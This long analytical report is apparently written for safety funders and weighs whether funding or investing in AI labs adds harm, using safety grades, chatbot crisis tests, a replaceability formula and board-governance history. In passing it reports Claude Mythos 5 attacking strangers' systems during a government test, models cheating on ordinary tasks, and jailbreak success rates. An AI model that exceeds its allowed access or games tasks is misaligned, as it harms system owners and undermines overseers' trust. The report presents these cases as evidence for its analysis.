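People who never use AI products benefit from them too. Google DeepMind's storm model is the clearest example. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the model's three-day hurricane forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which gives a coastal town about an extra day to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry found that through early September 2026 the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official ones. Forecasters can check the model against what each storm does, so this evidence is better than almost all the evidence on harms. It is less clear how many lives the model saves, since a warning helps only people who hear it and can leave.

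DeepMind's AlphaFold has also given biologists free predictions of the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Both are specialised tools, like the tutors that helped students learn, and would be a poor reason to support a lab that makes no such tools.

General models do help to repair software. The head of the NCSC said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that AI was helping people find and fix them faster than ever. Anthropic has given selected organisations its strongest models for this purpose through Project Glasswing. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports on a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported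 to maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though some repairs may not have reached the list yet.

The same AI cyber skills help both attackers and defenders, and the balance between them could change. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Defenders may do better in the longer term, since a flaw fixed once stays fixed for everyone who installs the update.

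### How far the labs caused each harm

| Harm | People affected | Strength of evidence | The lab's causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion | People and organisations whose records criminals took | Strong that it happened, weak on how much AI added | Anthropic supplied a tool that criminals misused; open models could have done some of the work |
| Covert propaganda | Readers of fake articles and documents | Strong on the attempts, weak on their effect | OpenAI supplied one tool among several |
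| Unordered attacks during tests | Software volunteers and owners of real systems | Strong, with no lasting damage found in AISI's test | Direct, mostly by Claude models, though testers' settings contributed |
| Strike on the Minab school | 156 civilians killed, including 120 children | Strong on the deaths, none public on Claude's part | Unknown; Claude reportedly ran in the targeting system |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | Moderate and disputed | Shared with the whole industry |
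| Pirated books | Authors and publishers of about 480,000 books | Strong | Direct; Anthropic downloaded and kept the copies |
| Air pollution in Memphis | Residents near Colossus 1 | Moderate for 2025, little since | None for the 2025 readings; Anthropic has rented the site since May 2026 |
| Higher electricity costs | Customers on the PJM grid | Moderate for data centres as a whole | Shared, and nobody has measured any lab's part |

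## Whether the favoured labs do less harm than their rivals

If OpenAI or Anthropic shrank, some of its users would stop using AI and others would switch to another company's products. A funder who wants to protect users therefore needs to know how harmful the alternatives are.

### Harm per user and total harm

A lab with good safeguards can do more harm than a careless one because it has more users. In an invented example, Lab A has 800 million users and seriously harms one in every 100,000 of them a year, or 8,000 people. Lab B has 100 million users and seriously harms four in every 100,000, or 4,000 people. Lab A harms twice as many people even though each of its users is a quarter as likely to be harmed.

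If Lab A lost 100 million users, it would harm 1,000 fewer people a year. If they all moved to Lab B, Lab B would harm 4,000 more, and the total would rise by 3,000. If only a tenth of them moved and the rest stopped using chatbots, Lab B would harm 400 more, and the total would fall by 600. The total would stay the same if the share who moved equalled Lab A's rate of harm divided by Lab B's, which is a quarter.

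A funder deciding whether to help a lab grow should compare rates of harm, but total harm matters more when paying for better safeguards. If Lab A harms twice as many people as Lab B, halving Lab A's rate would spare as many people as making Lab B perfectly safe. Nobody has measured the rate or total for a real lab, so the comparison has to rely on expert grades and tests.

### The AI Safety Index

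The broadest set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven reviewers, mostly academics, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Most areas concern openness, governance or preparation for catastrophe, so the overall grade is a poor guide to near-term harm. The "current harms" grade is more useful. The table compares each company's "current harms" grade with the one in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

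| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms, winter 2025 | Current harms, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F |

(The summer scorecard gives OpenAI a C overall and the accompanying text a C+. Its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+.)

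Nine indicators make up the "current harms" grade. Four are sets of published tests, which check, for example, whether a model refuses to help with fraud, leaks private information or lies under pressure. Three cover company practices: whether outsiders can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, whether the company marks AI-generated content, and how it treats users' data. The other two, on serious incidents and military use, were new in 2026. These additions and a slightly different panel could each explain some of the changes since winter.

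The test scores explain little about the grades. Alibaba's model scored highest on one set of tests and Z.ai's on another, both times ahead of Claude and GPT-5.5. xAI's Grok 4.3 matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets and beat it on the fourth, yet Google got a C and xAI an F. The reviewers failed xAI largely because of what people had done with its image generator, which these tests don't cover because they assess only written answers.

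The reviewers explicitly marked down only Anthropic for military work. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including Claude's reported link to the Minab strike, but liked its firm limits on domestic surveillance. This seems a little uneven, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, and xAI has offered its models to armed forces "without ideological constraints".

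The index has several other weaknesses as a measure of harm. It grades practices as well as outcomes, and does not adjust for how many users a company has. Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own documents and a survey that only five of the nine answered, and the institute could not check their claims. One reviewer called the area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agrees that it probably understates the damage. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a month before Claude Mythos 5 attacked strangers' systems during the British government's test.

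The institute also has a conflict of interest, because Tallinn co-founded it and has invested in Anthropic, the company with the best grades. Its campaign for limits on AI could also bias it against every lab. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts, and those reviewers set the grades. But its staff choose the indicators and gather the evidence, so the ranking needs support from other sources.

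### Direct tests of the chatbots

Some of that support comes from a test of how chatbots treat people in a suicidal crisis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six characters, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The characters held 960 long conversations with the public versions of six chatbots. Another model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as encouraging the plan or discouraging the character from seeing a professional.

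| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |

Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, so it failed mainly in how it responded. It also got worse as the danger grew. Its rate rose from 65% when the character had suicidal thoughts to 100% when the character had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%. Even so, Claude and GPT-5.5 each did something harmful at least once in nearly half of their conversations.

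Nobody has shown that these rates are proportional to real harm. If they are, and one in eight of the people in crisis who left Claude went to Grok while the rest gave up chatbots, the total harm to the group would stay the same. If the rival were GPT-5.5, three in five would have to switch to it for the harm to stay the same. Whether shrinking Anthropic would protect people in crisis therefore depends heavily on which rival they would choose.

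This test used simulated Singaporean users, and the OpenAI model that judged the conversations might favour OpenAI's products. But researchers in New York and London found a similar gap when they simulated a patient with psychosis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok advocated the patient's suicide, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs.

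Other tests have ranked the favoured labs lower. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to several models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 series answered directly more often than models from DeepSeek, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. A direct answer isn't always harmful, but the study also used prompts designed to draw out harmful material on self-harm, which GPT-5 produced 12% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.1, 44%. In 2025 The Decoder reported on a test of how far chatbots feed delusions. GPT-5 did best and DeepSeek's R1 did very badly, but Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, a model notorious for flattery. A company's position can evidently change from one model to the next, so funders have reason to distrust any ranking more than a few months old.

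Newer models generally seem safer. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. It found that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). Most would still help a visibly distressed user write a farewell note, sometimes recommending a helpline in the same reply.

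For less dramatic harms, the companies look more alike. The Stanford experiments on flattery covered models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the favoured labs, as Fortune (2026) notes, and flattery was widespread among them. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test of ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, with funding from Google's charitable arm. In emotional conversations, the models refrained from trying to keep the user talking only 1.7% of the time on average. Because all ten models faced the same scenarios, even the best model's rate cannot have exceeded 17%. The models were also poor at letting students do their own thinking. Moving a user from one of these chatbots to another would probably do little to reduce dependence or loss of skills.

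Tests of deliberate misuse show wide differences among the favoured labs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, covers models released in November 2026. Attempts to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8% for Neon. In a public contest that month, people attacked more than 20 models about 5.7 million times. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against a Nemotron model from Nvidia, the easiest. A patient attacker could still expect to break Terra about once in every 330 attempts.

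### Grok's images and Character.AI

In January 2026, people used xAI's Grok to digitally undress women and children in photographs and posted the results on X, Elon Musk's social network. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI blamed its users. Eleven days later it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but journalists found that the separate Grok app still allowed it.

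The institute lists no comparable episode at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, though OpenAI's record is serious in other ways. Its staff reportedly urged it to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user, but the company only closed the account, and the user later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Still, no favoured lab appears to have let its product be used to abuse so many bystanders so quickly, when a fairly simple restriction would have prevented much of the abuse.

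The scandal does not seem to have driven users away. Liao and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Grok's share of the American chatbot market reached 17.8% that January. If careless companies can keep growing through a scandal, a funder can't assume that people who leave a favoured lab will move to a safer one.

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, is harder to compare. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its characters, sued both Character.AI and Google in 2024. Former Google employees had founded Character.AI, and Google later hired them back. She alleged that Google was a "co-creator" that had supplied money, staff and technology, while Google said that Character.AI was a separate company that ran its own models. The parties settled this suit and four others in 2026, so no court decided who was right.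 If her claim was fair, the parent company of a favoured lab is partly responsible for the harm done by one of the worst rivals.

Character.AI also illustrates the difference between rates and totals. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2024, and a year later ChatGPT had about 40 times as many each week. In the crisis test, Character.AI's rate of seriously harmful conversations was about five times that of GPT-5.5. If equal shares of their users were in crisis, ChatGPT would still have seven or eight times as many of these conversations. The true gap is probably smaller, because Character.AI attracts more teenagers.

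### Whether careful labs raise standards

A favoured lab could still reduce harm at other companies if those companies copy its safeguards. Written safety frameworks have spread beyond the favoured labs to Meta and xAI, which had each published one by late 2025, so five of the nine companies in the index now have one. But one reviewer thought the thresholds in xAI's framework were "effectively non-binding", and even a strict framework aimed at catastrophes might not have stopped Grok from undressing people in images.

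Law seems to have done more to spread protections against near-term harm than labs copying one another. Google marks AI-generated text and images with SynthID, an invisible pattern that a detector can recognise. OpenAI developed a similar method for text but had not adopted it by June 2026. It labels images with data that anyone can remove. The Future of Life Institute found no text watermark at Anthropic. Chinese rules require DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which have much worse overall grades, to label AI-generated content. Chatbots have generally become better at handling suicidal users, which may also be due more to lawsuits and regulators than to imitation.

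The Pentagon's dealings with the labs offer some evidence both ways. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract after the company refused to allow two uses of its AI, one of which was domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks the next day, so Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier AI out of them. However, OpenAI soon added a clause against deliberate surveillance of this kind. Anthropic's refusal may have made that clause easier to demand, but OpenAI added it only after a public backlash.

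Standards have also slipped at the leading labs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause. OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release as early as April 2025, so one reviewer put too much of the blame on Anthropic in saying that its retreat in February 2026 had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, though Anthropic had run one before.

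For ordinary users, the clearest decline is in privacy. Anthropic used to train its models on consumers' conversations only if the user had agreed or if it had flagged the conversation for breaking its rules. In August 2025 it began training on them unless users opted out. All nine companies in the index now train on consumers' conversations by default, and Alibaba gives its users no way to opt out.

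## Whether a funder's money changes what a lab does

Even if a favoured lab does less harm than its rivals, a funder needs to know what difference the money makes. If somebody else would have paid, the grant adds little harm and prevents little. A simple formula combines the main considerations:

added harm = g(1 − r)(h − d·k) − v

- g is the sum the funder gives or invests.
- r is replaceability, the share of that sum that others would have supplied anyway.
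- h is the harm from each extra dollar the lab spends.
- d is the amount by which each of those dollars reduces rivals' spending.
- k is the harm from each dollar rivals spend.
- v is the harm the funder averts through influence, for example with a vote on the board.

If a funder gives a lab g dollars, and a fraction r of that replaces money the lab would have had anyway, the lab ends up with g(1 − r) extra dollars. The net harm from each extra dollar is h − d·k, where h is the lab's harm per dollar, d is how much a rival's spending falls for each extra dollar the lab spends, and k is the rival's harm per dollar. For example, if the rival spends 20 cents less for each extra dollar the lab spends, and does twice as much harm per dollar, the drop in the rival's harm offsets 40% of the lab's added harm.

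Both d and r can be negative. If the lab's spending provokes rivals into spending more, as critics of the AI race believe, d is negative. If a respected funder's gift persuades others to give too, r is negative and the lab gains more than the gift. "Harm" can mean either near-term harm or catastrophic risk, as long as it means the same thing in every term.

The lab's budget doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects nearly everything in it. At a small company, an extra million dollars can determine whether an experiment happens. It also has fewer backers and more reason to listen to each of them.

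### OpenAI in 2017

OpenAI spent $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was therefore worth 35% of its expenses in the first year and 19% in the second. (In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a new profit-making company, so the nonprofit's filings are no guide to the third year.)

Open Philanthropy may have paid its grant to OpenAI faster than planned. A note to OpenAI's accounts, reproduced in ProPublica's *Schedule O*, records that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The note doesn't name the donor, but Open Philanthropy still owed exactly that amount after its first instalment. If Open Philanthropy was the donor, its grant covered 37% of OpenAI's expenses over those two years.

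Some people thought at the time that $30 million was trivial to an organisation that had announced $1 billion in pledges. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that this made the deal worse, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement. In the discussion that followed, he said the gift was a problem whether it enlarged OpenAI, which he thought was making AI more dangerous, or mostly improved its reputation.

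One of his readers pointed out that the $1 billion had only been pledged, and most of it never came in. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, according to OpenAI (2024). Open Philanthropy's grant was about 22% of the total raised.

Moskovitz, who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that this grant was replaceable despite its size. He thought it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. Most likely, he thought, OpenAI would have run low on cash sooner, and so created its for-profit company and turned to investors before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He recalled that Sam Altman was happy for Open Philanthropy to join but not worried if it declined. He even hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down.

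All this implies that r was close to 1. Moskovitz has an interest in that answer, but he reread some of the messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky before giving it. Open Philanthropy also wrote in 2017 that OpenAI had other significant sources of money.

Musk, the biggest of those sources, gave about $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017 (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). Altman testified in May 2026 that Musk then stopped his quarterly gifts of $5 million because the other founders would not give him control. He also testified that this left OpenAI with very little time before its cash ran out (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million (The Verge Today, 2026, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*).

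The tax filing for 2018 shows contributions of $49.9 million, which supports Altman's account, though he had a reason to stress how poor OpenAI was because he was defending its decision to take investors' money. If other donors had been eager to replace Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would probably not have missed its target by half. New donors came forward when Musk left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI listed Tallinn among them. So the money of safety funders as a group is a little harder to replace than any one funder's.

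The answer also depends on the period. In 2017 and 2018, r may have been as low as a half, because donors were scarce. Over five years it was probably much closer to 1, since Microsoft and others proved willing to pay for OpenAI's work. But they paid partly because of results that the early donations had funded. This kind of research is unpredictable, and each extra experiment is another chance of a result that impresses the next investor.

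The table shows how much the added harm depends on r. It uses invented values, in which $1 million of OpenAI's spending causes one unit of harm (h = 1) and $1 million of rivals' spending causes one and a half (k = 1.5). The last two columns give the added harm from one year's $10 million, before subtracting anything for influence.

| r | Extra money for OpenAI | Share of its 2017 expenses | Harm if rivals spend 20 cents less per dollar | Harm if rivals spend 50 cents more per dollar |
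|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $15 million | 52% | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| 0 | $10 million | 35% | 7 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | $5 million | 17% | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | $1 million | 3% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | None | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If others would have supplied half the money and rivals cut their spending slightly, the board seat had to avert more than 3.5 units of harm a year to justify the grant. If others would have supplied nine-tenths of the money, 0.7 units would have been enough.

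OpenAI had no product in 2017, so it took no customers from other companies. Its later releases prompted Google and others to spend more, so the last column is probably more accurate. Karnofsky took a more favourable view in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, guessing that if OpenAI had never existed, a similar company less interested in the dangers would have taken its place. That would make d·k large in the formula, and the grant might have reduced harm even without a board seat.

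### Anthropic in 2021 and 2026

Critics and supporters of Anthropic's first funding round disagree less about r, the share of the money the company would have raised anyway, than about other questions. Tallinn thinks Anthropic could have raised the $124 million elsewhere, and Ellen accepts that it probably could have raised a few hundred million. If r was 0.9, the round left Anthropic only $12.4 million better off. If r was 0.5, it left Anthropic $62 million better off, which is a lot for a company with no revenue.

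The amounts venture capitalists invested in similar companies suggest that the higher value is about right. Cohere, a Canadian company co-founded by former Google researchers, raised $40 million in September 2021 and another $125 million the following February. Anthropic's team was better known. FTX's $500 million in 2022 would have been much harder to replace, because few investors were putting that much into language models before ChatGPT.

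Neither figure includes the value of the endorsement that came with the money, which may have helped Anthropic recruit. An accountant could treat that value as extra money and lower r accordingly, but nobody has estimated how many people joined because of the endorsement.

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to Fortune, so $30 million was less than 0.2% of it, or about four hours' sales. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company also expects to keep about $117 billion from its flotation and the private share sale alongside it. Anthropic could pay for almost any project that a safety funder might offer to support, so restricting a grant to safety research would make little difference to what the company spends.

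Suppose r is now 0.99. With the values in the table's fourth column, a $30 million grant would leave Anthropic $300,000 better off and add about 0.2 units of harm. The same grant in 2017, with r at 0.5, would have added 10.5 units over three years, or 50 times as much. A grant now would also give the funder much less influence, so a funder who wants to change what Anthropic does has little reason to make one.

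Even enormous sums can be replaceable. Google paid about $10 billion for Anthropic shares when the company went public. Until then, Anthropic could have asked Google for another $20 billion under an earlier agreement, subject to conditions. Zinner reports that the purchase reduced the amount Anthropic could still request to $10 billion. Anthropic got cash sooner and with more certainty, but the maximum total it could get from Google hardly changed.

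### Selling shares and voting them

Many safety funders now have to decide what to do with shares they already own. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading, but buyers paid the shareholders who sold, not Anthropic, so a funder who sells takes no money away from the company.

Selling could still hurt the company indirectly. If enough investors refuse to own its shares, the remaining investors have to hold more of them than they would like, and will do so only at a lower price. The company then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money, and the shares it pays its staff with are worth less.

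In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much ethical selling raises a company's cost of capital, the return investors demand. They found that the effect depends on how much of all investors' wealth belongs to people who refuse to hold the shares, how much of the market those people avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest. Most shares have close substitutes, so a slightly higher return is enough to get other investors to buy. Using American data, they calculated that ethical selling had raised the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To raise it by a full point, ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of all investable wealth.

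Anthropic may be a slightly better target for divestment than an oil company, since investors can't buy shares in many other frontier labs. But a funder who sold $5 billion of Anthropic shares would be selling about a third of 1% of the company, and others would very probably buy them at almost the same price.

Keeping shares and voting them can work better than selling them. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales modelled companies that can pay to pollute less. If most shareholders care even slightly about the damage, voting leads companies to clean up whenever the benefit to society exceeds the cost. Selling doesn't achieve this, because selfish investors buy the cheaper shares and undo part of the effect. But if most shareholders are selfish, they win every vote, and selling works better, though still imperfectly.

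*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If they vote together, outside shareholders cannot outvote them. So neither selling nor voting gives a funder much power over the company.

Shareholders can also change a company by talking to its managers. *Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, studied more than 2,000 such approaches by one large investor to American companies, and about 18% succeeded. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (2020), a review by Julian Kölbel and colleagues, found good evidence that such engagement works and weaker evidence that moving money changes companies. Kölbel and colleagues thought moving money was most likely to matter for companies that struggle to raise it elsewhere.

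That is why buying new shares in a young company differs from trading shares in a listed one. The young company receives the cash, it may have few other offers, and the buyer can ask for a board seat or other conditions before paying. *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?* (2013), by Paul Brest and Kelly Born, similarly argues that an investment has an impact only if the company does more, or does better, than it would have otherwise. But investors sometimes compete to get into a fashionable startup, and then r is close to 1 from the beginning.

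### What the OpenAI board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI mainly to gain influence over the lab. OpenAI's tax filings list Karnofsky as an unpaid director from 2017 to 2021, but very little is public about what he did on the board. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was unsure how much more anyone could legally disclose, and added that it is hard to show what any one director changed.

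OpenAI made several cautious decisions in those years. Its 2018 charter promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, partly because it feared people would use it to write fake news. When it began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it reviewed the applications customers built before allowing them to launch. Karnofsky may have encouraged some of this, but many OpenAI staff had the same worries, and nobody has published evidence that he was responsible.

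The board also made decisions that pushed OpenAI towards commercial products. When Musk left in February 2018, Karnofsky was one of four remaining directors, according to OpenAI. Altman testified that the board then approved a for-profit company that could sell shares to investors. How Karnofsky voted or argued is not public. He may have thought the change was unavoidable, or won conditions such as the original cap on investors' profits. Open Philanthropy planned to review the partnership every year but does not appear to have published any reviews.

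After Karnofsky left in 2021, OpenAI's board still included people with ties to safety funders. Helen Toner, who joined that year, had worked at Open Philanthropy. She said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors therefore could not ask for safety tests before OpenAI released the product behind most of the alleged harm to its users.

On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He was back within days. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and the new one "would work with me". Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever lost their seats, and only Adam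 D'Angelo stayed.

The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff or its main investor. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". Fried and Idan Reiter compare the directors with the independent directors Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's directors decided to stop sales in Israeli settlements by not renewing a licence. After a costly row, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there.

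Fried is judging with hindsight. For several days it was unclear who would win, and if Altman had stayed out, people might now regard the $30 million as a bargain. It is also hard to know how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had never acted. Still, the influence Open Philanthropy had paid for was greatest while OpenAI was small, and had mostly gone a year after ChatGPT came out.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

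Anthropic's founders tried to build something more durable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can appoint most of its directors. Trustees choose their own successors, so neither a shareholder nor a donor can buy a place. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, lists the four trustees in October 2026:

- Neil Shah, the chair, used to be managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded.
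- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Richard Fontaine is a national security expert.
- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard.

A fifth place was vacant. Safety funders thus have personal ties to the trust but no formal power over it.

Anthropic's trust chooses four of the company's seven directors and can stop some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The founders' shares let them elect the other three. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, shareholders would struggle to sue directors for putting safety ahead of profit.

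The trust has four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, but it can count on only three in a serious dispute with the founders. 凤凰网 reports that if the trust wants to fill the fourth seat, or to remove its holder without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive.

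One of the trust's four board seats was also empty in October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the rules then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break tied votes. He would therefore have had the deciding vote with three directors on each side. Anthropic expected to revise its charter before the flotation, so the rule may have changed since.

It is also unclear who can abolish the trust. Fried told Gioino in June that a large enough majority of investors could end it and remove the directors it had chosen. He considered this a strength, because trustees who fear dismissal will avoid extreme decisions. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust's unpublished agreement. If the founders' votes count towards the majority, outside investors can no longer end the trust without the founders' help. The trust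 would then depend mainly on the founders for protection against Wall Street investors, even though the founders are the people it is most likely to need to restrain.

The trust is not publicly known to have ever overruled Anthropic's management. Its members may have changed decisions in private, or the company may so far have done roughly what they wanted. The trust gives a funder reason to expect somewhat more caution from Anthropic than from an ordinary company, but it would exist whether or not the funder gave another dollar, so it adds nothing to v.

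### Influence over near-term harm

No publicly documented case shows a safety funder's influence leading a lab to reduce a near-term harm. Three decisions come closest. OpenAI held back GPT-2 and ran early checks on GPT-3 customers while Karnofsky was on its board, but nobody has traced either decision to him. Anthropic's delay of Mythos limited criminals' access to a powerful hacking tool, but Tallinn says he did not directly bring about the delay.

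Directors work in confidence, so a director's success might never become public. These funders were also not trying to influence near-term harm. A director who spent four years asking about chatbots and teenagers might have achieved more, though OpenAI had no chatbot for most of Karnofsky's term.

Until better evidence appears, a funder should set v close to zero when trying to offset near-term harm. Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, could improve the evidence by publishing the yearly reviews of the OpenAI grant, if OpenAI waived any duty of confidentiality.

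## Complicity, profit and conflicts of interest

If others would have supplied every dollar a funder gives a lab, the gift adds no harm. Many people still feel it is wrong to fund a harmful business or profit from one. Philosophers have argued about that feeling for decades, mostly using examples about weapons and war.

### George the chemist

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man argues that the laboratory's work will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job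 will go to someone with no such scruples, who would probably speed up the research.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this was wrong. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, and the utilitarian expects him to drop that commitment because of what another man would do. Williams thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that a theory that ignores this is an attack on their integrity.

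The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that Williams used "integrity" to mean something closer to wholeness, a person's ability to act from their own projects and not merely serve everyone else's. He did not mean keeping one's hands clean, and he did not think that people should stay out of wrongdoing whatever the consequences. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should.

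A safety funder could face a version of George's choice. The founders of a new lab offer shares to an investor who fears what they are building. If the investor declines, a venture capitalist who never thinks about safety will buy the shares. The investor's gains would pay for safety research, just as George's salary would feed his children.

George's case differs from the investor's in some important ways. George would do the research with less zeal than his rival, but a worried investor's dollar buys as many chips as anyone else's, so the investor has to do something more to make a difference, such as using a vote well or giving away the gains. George also rejects the laboratory's whole purpose, while most uses of AI are harmless or helpful. Williams could ignore the example George sets, partly because George has no public role, but a well-known funder's decision can influence other investors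 and people looking for jobs.

It is also less clear which choice would betray a safety funder's commitments. Someone devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe might refuse to help build the technology, or might want to get close enough to influence it. If the funder is right about the stakes, they are more like Jim's than George's. Unlike Jim, though, the funder has to guess what would happen after a refusal.

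### Two accounts of complicity

Complicity is moral responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. People usually become complicit by knowingly contributing to the wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether the contribution has to make a difference.

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, however little they change the result. They take part by intending to do their share of a common project. If one friend brings wine to a picnic and another brings cheese, each can say "we had a picnic", although neither provided all of it.

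*Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the airmen who firebombed Dresden in 1945. Even if an airman had no effect on the number of people killed, he has a lasting moral connection to the deaths that someone at home in Iowa does not have. That connection might call for regret, self-scrutiny or support for peace with Germany.

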